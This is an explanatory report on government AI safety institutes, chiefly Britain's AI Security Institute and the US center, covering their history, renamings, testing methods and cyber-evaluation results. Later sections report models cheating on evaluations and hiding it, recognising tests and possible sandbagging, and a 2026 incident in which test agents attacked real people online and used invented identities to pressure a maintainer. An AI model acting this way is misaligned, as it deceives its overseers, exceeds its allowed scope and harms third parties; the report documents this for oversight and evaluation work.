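# Government AI safety institutes and evaluation based on democratic values

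## What is a government AI safety institute, and where did the idea come from?

An AI safety institute is a technical body, run or backed by a government, that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than ten governments now have a similar body. Official names vary and keep changing. Britain's body is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Its American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department, has had three names in three years, so it is called the US center here.

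Most of these institutes cannot make a company do anything. They test a model only with its developer's agreement, an arrangement called voluntary access, and a developer that has agreed before may later refuse.

### The vocabulary of testing

Institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the definition that governments adopted at a summit in November 2023, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A frontier model from 2023 is now far behind the frontier, so institutes have to keep testing new models to stay useful.

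An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, which Scale AI built with the US center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use, which surprised Scale's research lead more than any other result.

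A fixed set of questions like this is a benchmark, and it gives only a quick reading. *Our First Year*, a review of UK AISI's first twelve months by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, describes two slower methods. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers. For example, a specialist in computer intrusion might spend a day trying to get a model to plan a break-in that its developer trained it to refuse. In an uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI help, and the testers measure how much the help improved their results.

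Pre-deployment testing is any of this work done before the developer releases the model. For example, a company might give an institute access to an unreleased model so that the company can fix weaknesses before the public finds them.

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and extra effort to bring out a model's full ability. For example, a tester might let a model run code and give it twenty attempts at breaking into a practice server, rather than asking once and recording a failure. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed the "evaluation-capability gap", where testers underestimate a system, among the problems the new institute might work on.

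### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced AI systems. Most of the testing took place inside the companies that had built the systems, and nobody outside could verify the results. There was also no common standard of quality, so two companies could both report that they had tested for biological risks and mean quite different things. The UK Government paper proposed an outside tester, free of commercial pressure, whose evaluations would be "publicly accountable".

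Ministers' second argument was that some tests depend on state secrets. To judge whether a model's answer brings somebody closer to a working chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and states don't share that knowledge. The paper concluded that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security.

The government itself also knew too little about AI. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and the institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise". *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a reason why a single inquiry would not have been enough: developers and users keep extending what a model can do, for instance by connecting it to new tools, and a test that works today may not work on the next model.

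People tend to find the argument about secrets the most persuasive, but it applies to fewer risks than the argument about verification. It covers weapons and serious cyber-attacks, but it is no reason for a government to test for biased outputs, manipulation or effects on democracy. The British paper listed all three among its early priorities, and a university could study them without a security clearance. If a state is to test for them, the reason has to be accountability. The American case is odder still, because the US center's job is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, according to the remit on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page of its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center does this in coordination with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies, and any classified knowledge used in the testing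 presumably comes from them.

### From a taskforce to a model that others copied

The idea is usually credited to Britain. In April 2023, its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In early November, the government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

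The British institute has always been larger than the American one. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the British institute at around £100 million and dozens of researchers, and the American one at $10 million and about a dozen staff. The funding gap remains. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

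Japan set up an institute in February 2024. The European Union launched its AI Office at about the same time, but the office is a regulator with a testing unit inside it. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to build compatible testing methods, and they later tested models together. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific agreements than Bletchley had. According to Ilott and Leung, 28 international partners agreed that, unless developers take appropriate precautions, frontier models should not have certain abilities, including offensive chemical and biological capabilities and the ability to evade human oversight. Sixteen companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. Governments also announced an international network of institutes at the summit.

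By then other countries were setting up similar institutes. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, its Digital Trust Centre, Canada set aside C$50 million, and France planned an AI Evaluation Center. Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents by the British institute's first anniversary. Araujo and colleagues suspected that France was the start of a second wave with more focus on innovation and the benefits of AI, which might appeal to developing countries. They noted that the discussion in India was mostly about health, education and agriculture. They had too little information in August 2024 to say more, and they left China's AI Safety Network out of the comparison because the government seemed to have little to do with it.

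### The first wave

Araujo and colleagues focused mainly on the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan. Each was a technical body inside government, with specialists doing hands-on work. Their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI, not everything to do with AI in their countries, and none had regulatory powers. All three put evaluations at the center of their work, and Araujo and colleagues sorted the activity around evaluations into research, standards and cooperation.

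The institutes' research is mostly practical. They develop better tests, study how to make models safer, and provide grants and tools that draw more people into the field. Their standards are guidelines and procedures that shape how others test, and were voluntary for companies in Japan and the United States. The institutes also promote cooperation by bringing together companies, officials and academics at home and other governments abroad.

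Araujo and colleagues presented this account as a simplified snapshot, and they recorded existing criticisms of the institutes. Some critics thought the institutes had specialised too narrowly and were neglecting either national competitiveness or fairness and bias, depending on the critic. Others thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or were close enough to industry that they might lose their impartiality.

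### What the new names changed

Since then two of the three have dropped the word "safety".

| Date | Country | New name | What it signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | Attention to the most capable models |
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute | A lasting body, with social harms in scope as well as weapons |
| November 2023 | US | AI Safety Institute | A counterpart to the British institute |
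| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute | More weight on attack and misuse |
| 3 June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Support for industry, and national security in place of "safety" |
| Late September 2026 (exact day unclear) | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | A change of vocabulary, with the same tasks |

It is easy to read too much into the British change, because security was in the institute's scope alongside safety from the beginning, and UK AISI had always tested for cyber-attacks and for chemical and biological misuse. Still, "security" brings to mind hostile states and criminals more readily than discrimination or trust in institutions, which the founding paper had also committed the institute to examining.

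The American change of June 2025 was more contentious. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he promised, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk, that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the same statement committed the center to national security standards. He read the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation". Others saw mostly continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

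The word "safety" was dropped late, which is some evidence for the second view. Only days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan that kept "safety" in the name and a draft press release that kept largely the same responsibilities. But the remit that followed differs from the first-wave description in ways that matter more than the name.

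The 2026 renaming followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers exactly what American law already defines as AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found departments using both terms, sometimes on the same web page. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's old AI topic page under a new title, was last edited on 30 September, and the center's new name appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), from 12 October. The center's duties did not change. The items on foreign systems, work with other agencies and American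 interests abroad match the Commerce Department's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The account of the first wave no longer fully fits those duties. NIST asks the center to test for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, which were familiar concerns for first-wave institutes. It also asks the center to assess the systems of "adversary" countries, look for hidden backdoors in them and follow the state of international competition. The center has assessed GLM-5.2, for example, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Abroad, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards. This differs greatly from the cooperation Araujo and colleagues described. The center also shares less of what it finds, since the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing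 reports on the leading models, according to a June article by Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Among the critics who wanted a broader mandate, Washington has satisfied those worried about competitiveness but not those worried about fairness and bias.

These institutes have remained technical bodies, and those in Britain and the United States still have no legal powers. The British government said in 2024 that it planned to put its institute on a statutory footing, but UK AISI still works by agreement.

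### Regulators, standards bodies and private evaluators

A regulator such as the EU AI Office can demand information from developers and impose sanctions. The British institute's founding paper said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Ilott and Leung likewise wrote a year later that their tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". In May 2025, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick said he wanted a place where somebody had checked whether a model was safe, then added, "we're not going to regulate it".

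ABC News draws a good comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. An AI safety institute similarly tests AI systems and publishes some of its findings, withholding sensitive ones, but it doesn't prescribe standards.

A standards body publishes agreed methods so that two laboratories measuring the same thing can expect the same answer, but it need not test any particular product. An AI safety institute tests specific companies' models and reports the results to the government. For example, it might take a standards body's procedure for measuring how much help a model gives a novice chemist and run it on one company's model. The distinction is less clear in the United States, because the US center helps industry develop voluntary standards and is part of NIST, which has long been a standards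 body. This is partly why critics complained of duplication.

Private evaluators also run tests, sometimes the same ones the institutes run. Scale AI built DualChem under a February 2025 research agreement with the US center, and it kept the questions private because models that have already seen a test learn to do well on it. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and it implies that less of the technical work requires a government than the institutes' founders supposed. Fenkell also said that interpreting the results and making policy from them has to remain the government's job. The government also chose the subject in this case, picking chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

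## How does an institute test a model, and how far can the result be trusted?

UK AISI has published much about its methods, so its evaluations are fairly easy to follow from start to finish. Its October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, sets out the general procedure. Its November 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a good recent example of that procedure.

### From access to publication

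An evaluation begins when a developer agrees to give the institute access, which no British law requires. Ordinary access isn't enough to test for dangerous abilities, because a public chatbot will often refuse to help break into a computer system, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI had not yet released the model and the institute could use it without the cyber safeguards.

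The tester also needs a threat model, which is a specific path from something the model can do to some harm. For example, a model that can find its way through a company's network might let a small criminal group steal research that only a skilled team could have reached before. The test's details depend on this path. If the danger comes from inexperienced attackers, the prompts should read like ones inexperienced people would write, and AISI suggests copying them from recorded conversations between such people and a model. The institute also wanted to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold, so that nobody could move it after seeing the score, but in 2024 this was still a long-term aim.

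A test task has to simulate a harm without causing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's task was Zero Energy, which UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the institute's hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people can attack safely, and this one imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges planted a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no such route. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login. The testers gave it nothing but its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research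 systems.

The next step is elicitation. The methods AISI lists include rewording the prompts, adjusting the model's settings, giving it extra training on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and scaffolding. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it, for example, manage files, use the internet, or look at its own results and try again. Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is if testers tune the scaffolding on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

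Test results also depend on the computing budget. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number per attempt. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. UK AISI has applied a limit of 2.5 million to many shorter tasks. That limit would have ended the run about 3% of the way in, and the testers would have recorded a failure.

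Models don't do the same thing every time, so testers repeat the task, in GPT-6.2 Astra's case 12 times. Those runs were easy to grade, since the model either recovered the administrator's credential or didn't. Open questions, such as how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong, are much harder to grade. For these, experts write a rubric of what a correct answer must contain, and a language model marks the answers against it. The institute calibrates this automatic marker with scores from human experts.

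A score also needs a point of comparison. UK AISI compares models with other models or with people, who may be experts or novices depending on the threat model. Comparisons with people depend on choices that are easy to overlook, such as whether the volunteers had internet access, how long they had, and whether they had an incentive to do well. On Zero Energy, the comparison was with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt.

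Finally, the institute gives the developer feedback, which the developer can use to strengthen a safeguard. The institute may also publish its findings. UK AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that the model meets the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The public therefore got an outside check on OpenAI's assessment, but only after the model's release.

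### The main kinds of test

Apart from experiments on persuasion, UK AISI's tests range from automated question sets, which take days, to studies with human volunteers, which take weeks. Under a scheme it was piloting in 2024, the institute starts with the automated tests. If the results suggest a relevant jump in ability, staff spend one or two weeks trying harder to bring it out. If the jump is large, experts spend several weeks red-teaming the model, and the institute may also run a study with volunteers. This is sensible for an institute with little time before a release, but it relies heavily on the automated tests. If they miss an ability, the institute won't go on to the slower tests. AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how far results from one tier could substitute for results from the next.

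Question sets like DualChem cover a lot of material quickly. But a model that answers chemistry questions well may be of little use to somebody whose experiment keeps failing. The institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and works by itself over many steps. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a string of characters in a computer system and the model has to find it. These exercises are easy to score and can be set at any level of difficulty.

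A cyber range joins many such problems into one long attack. The Last Ones, an older UK AISI range, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. A model that can complete each step separately might still fail partway through the full attack, which short tasks wouldn't reveal.

A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. It provides the most direct evidence about misuse because it measures what a person can do with the model. However, these studies are slow, and testers have to choose harmless tasks, so the evidence about real weapons is still indirect. UK AISI uses the studies partly to work out what level of performance on the automated tests should cause concern.

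Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get a protected model to misbehave. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's restrictions across many requests, and said it worked on the best-defended systems. The risk from a released model depends on both what it could do for an attacker with the safeguards off and how easily an attacker could get past them. Zero Energy addresses only the first part, a limit that headlines about a model "breaking into" a network tend to leave out.

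UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework it made public in April 2024. Inspect handles the parts that most tests share: sending prompts, holding a conversation over several turns, running an agent with its tools, and having one model grade another. The institute has since added a public collection of dozens of evaluations, tools for isolating agents from other systems, and Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing the long transcripts agents produce. A related tool, optstop, keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise.

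A shared framework makes it easier for two laboratories to run a test in the same way, but it doesn't establish what good practice is. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance on good practice only in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outsiders also can't reproduce a result without the tasks, which an institute may have good reason to keep private.

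### What the cyber tests have found

One way to track progress is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. UK AISI calls this the time horizon and usually quotes it at 80% reliability, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. That raises the implied annual growth from about 2.8 times to nearly six times.

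Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. UK AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. Part of the difficulty is that the tests were becoming too easy for the models. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Once a model solves nearly every task in a set, the results show little more than a lower bound on its ability.

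AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or reliably block misuse after release. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

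Both figures come from tests of GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, with ten runs per model, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. UK AISI treats the result from The Last Ones as weaker evidence because the institute has many short tasks but few ranges.

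The lag varies by task, which the headline figure doesn't show. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, was only five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a non-frontier closed model released seven months earlier. However, a full-length run on the range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker may accept a weaker model if it allows about seventy attempts for the same money.

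The comparison also doesn't cover the large gains that began with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched earlier closed models, and the institute said its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those gains. In July, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, still trailed the leading American closed models.

Zero Energy is the most striking result so far.

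| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Building the range took five months, slightly longer than the doubling time the institute had estimated in February, which helps explain why the test was out of date soon after it was ready.

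The institute listed many caveats. The simulated network is small and has no cloud services, unlike most company networks today. Its software updates dated from before September 2026, and one of the built-in Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require. This weakens the claim that the models can beat this network design, but it affects the comparison between models less, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same router settings and still failed.

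The most important caveat is probably that the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack in progress. A real intruder who spends 15 hours inside a company's network gives the staff many chances to notice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders, because models may soon have solved most tests that consist of passive, vulnerable systems. Other limitations may have made the model look less capable than it is. UK AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all have improved the results.

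### What a failed test rules out

Testers learn more about a model's abilities from a success than from a failure. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can break into that network, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, that it succeeds only occasionally, or that the testers didn't bring the ability out.

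The second possibility is easy to quantify. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with n straight failures. The answer is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If a model fails all 40 of its runs, its true success rate could still be about 3/40, or 7.5%, which is roughly one success in every 13 attempts.

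Suppose the true success rate is 2%. A tester who makes 40 attempts has a 45% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one, because 1 − 0.98^100 is 0.87. The attacker needs only one success and can often keep trying until the money runs out.

More runs can lower the upper limit, but they get expensive. Getting it down to 2% takes about 150 failures in a row, which would cost about $25,000 at $168 each, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. An upper limit of 0.1% would take 3,000 runs and half a million dollars. A government can afford this for one task, but hardly for every task and model in the few days before a release.

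TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The most capable comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. This is good evidence of a large gap, but if the tasks are a fair sample, Kimi K3 might still succeed on about 7% of similar ones.

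Treating every attempt as independent probably overstates the evidence. UK AISI's set of 70 short tasks includes eight at expert level, with five attempts at each, or 40 in total. If a model lacks the one technique that a task requires, it will probably fail all five times, and the last four failures add almost no information. If the attempts are instead counted as eight independent results, one per task, failing all of them would be compatible with a success rate as high as 31% on similar tasks.

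The same arithmetic applies to success. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 78% of the time. It may therefore fail occasionally, but even a 78% success rate would concern a defender.

However, more runs cannot make up for poor elicitation. The calculation gives a limit on the success rate with the tools, prompts and budget that the testers used. Somebody with better tools has a different p, and the 40 failures provide very little evidence about its value.

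### Models that cheat

A model can also pass a test without having the ability that the test was supposed to measure. UK AISI's July 2026 study of its own cyber evaluations, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model might search the internet for somebody else's solution, or attack the software that runs the test instead of the system it is supposed to break into. The word doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anybody.

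The institute used a language model to read the record of each run and flag cheating. It refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat, at rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview over 475 runs each. With that many runs, chance alone can move rates like these by about three percentage points either way. The three OpenAI models are therefore hard to tell apart, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and UK AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. The true rates may be higher, since the monitor can miss cases.

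Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they didn't reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning wasn't enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

The study counted attempts to cheat, many of which fail, so it does not mean that the institute's published scores are inflated by a tenth. UK AISI also has people review the transcripts for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody can count the cases that reviewers missed. The review also takes time, which is scarce before a release. In the worst case, cheating can make a result unusable. The institute says that cheating significantly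 affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent American testing group.

The US center, CAISI, also found this problem when it searched its own logs with a similar tool. It reported several examples of models that had found the solution somewhere or had gamed the scoring. NIST explains that agents are especially prone to this because they can write and run code, which gives them many unintended ways to complete a task.

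### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than it does in use. For instance, it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. An institute can't easily hide that a test is a test. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

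Whether a model can recognise a test matters more for some tests than for others. A model can't fake a successful break-in, so recognising the test can't explain the Zero Energy successes, though it could in principle explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Tests of whether a model will behave well are more vulnerable, since a model that knows it is being watched would be expected to behave well. UK AISI compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging in December 2025, but the problem remains hard to rule out.

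### The tested version and the released one

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, has objected that the version a government tests may differ from the one the developer releases. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with its safeguards off, and both conditions make the tested version different from the one the public uses.

How much this matters depends on the test. The safeguards are switched off deliberately, and a model's underlying ability to attack a network is unlikely to vanish in the last week before launch. But a developer can change filters and refusals quickly, so a good safeguard result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Changes after release matter too. AISI listed several that might justify a new test, including web search, further training for a particular field, and new agent software from other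 companies. It called a single test before release a "snapshot" and thought it would be better to test at intervals throughout a model's life.

### The incident of summer 2026

Testing can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. Agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour and disclosed the incident in early August.

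AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models, in which the agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by inventing identities and using them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the attempt and refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

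Ten of the 122 runs went out of bounds, and nine of those involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. It had 43 runs, so its rate was about one in five, compared with about one in twelve overall. This rate is hard to generalise from because most of the activity came from a single agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, since some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

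UK AISI had chosen the conditions that made this possible. It gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agents' full ability. The agents had no instruction not to deceive people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need one. The institute could detect strange traffic afterwards but wasn't monitoring the evaluation live. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

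The cheating study, which UK AISI published on 21 July, contained a warning of the actions against real people that began on 25 July. It described a model that faced an accidentally impossible task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Three of the institute's prominent cyber reports in 2026 mention a task that the testers had set up wrongly, counting Zero Energy's router. The institute deserves credit for disclosing all three errors, but such errors are evidently common enough that a reader should expect some in evaluations that don't mention any.

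UK AISI still couldn't establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. A model that mistakes the real world for part of a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. This is the reverse of the usual worry that models will recognise when they are being tested.

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had made three changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. It tightened control over internet access, which testers must now justify in each case. It introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. It also reassessed how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its limits.

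These changes may make a test understate the danger, because a more tightly contained agent is less like a real attacker. The institute had also begun turning the incident into a test. In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind, this time in simulation, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it blamed on a faulty set-up in an outside evaluator's environment. It then paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models for several weeks, according to a news report on the website of WDEZ, an American radio station. A government institute that tests by agreement can lose access in the same way, even through someone else's mistake.

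## What can the UK's AI Security Institute do without legal powers?

UK AISI can ask for a model, test it, and tell the developer, ministers and the public what it found. It can't make a company hand over a model, report an accident or delay a release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but warns that its way of working has been under threat, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Both judgements seem right. The institute has achieved a lot through that goodwill, but any company can stop cooperating.

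### Inside the government

For its first years, UK AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and almost immediately merged that department with the Department for Business and Trade (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) thought the changes scattered responsibility for technology across the government.

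As a result, it is a little unclear which department the institute now belongs to. At the end of November its website still listed it under the old department. It most likely moved with its colleagues into the merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, issued September's ministerial statement on AI and announced the institute's new vice-chair. No Act of Parliament set the institute up, so a prime minister can move or rename it without a vote.

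The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, was in May both its chief technology officer and an adviser to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer. She is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). People who run the institute have therefore had direct access to the centre of government under two prime ministers, which helps the institute considerably because it can only persuade.

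The budget is large for an institute of this kind. ABC News's comparison with the US center implies roughly $80 million a year. The government has since announced another £500 million, on top of £200 million from its last spending review, but that money also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it is a poor guide to what the institute will get. Staff may be harder to secure than money, since the institute pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited very well.

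### What developers agree to, and why

The AI Security Institute makes arrangements with companies individually. For example, it has a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, which it describes as an expansion of their existing work together. Such a memorandum records what the two parties intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court.

In practice, developers have given the institute much better access to their models than paying customers get. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November, OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

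Companies have their own reasons to agree to testing. They get skilled testers who can draw on government expertise, and they learn about weaknesses privately, while there is still time to fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the testing is useful to developers, but weaker evidence that the institute influences them, because a developer can fix the flaws that are easy to fix and release the model with the rest.

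The institute can do some of its work without a developer's agreement. It could compare Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 with the leading closed models without asking the Chinese developers. This is useful if companies become less cooperative, but the institute can only test open-weight models this way after their release.

### Advice that ministers use

The institute's results can also influence people other than developers. In April 2026, its test of one company's model helped two ministers make their case to businesses in general. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to British business leaders, that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. The accompanying announcement, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (WiredGov, 2026),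 cites the institute's finding of substantially greater capabilities in models such as Mythos.

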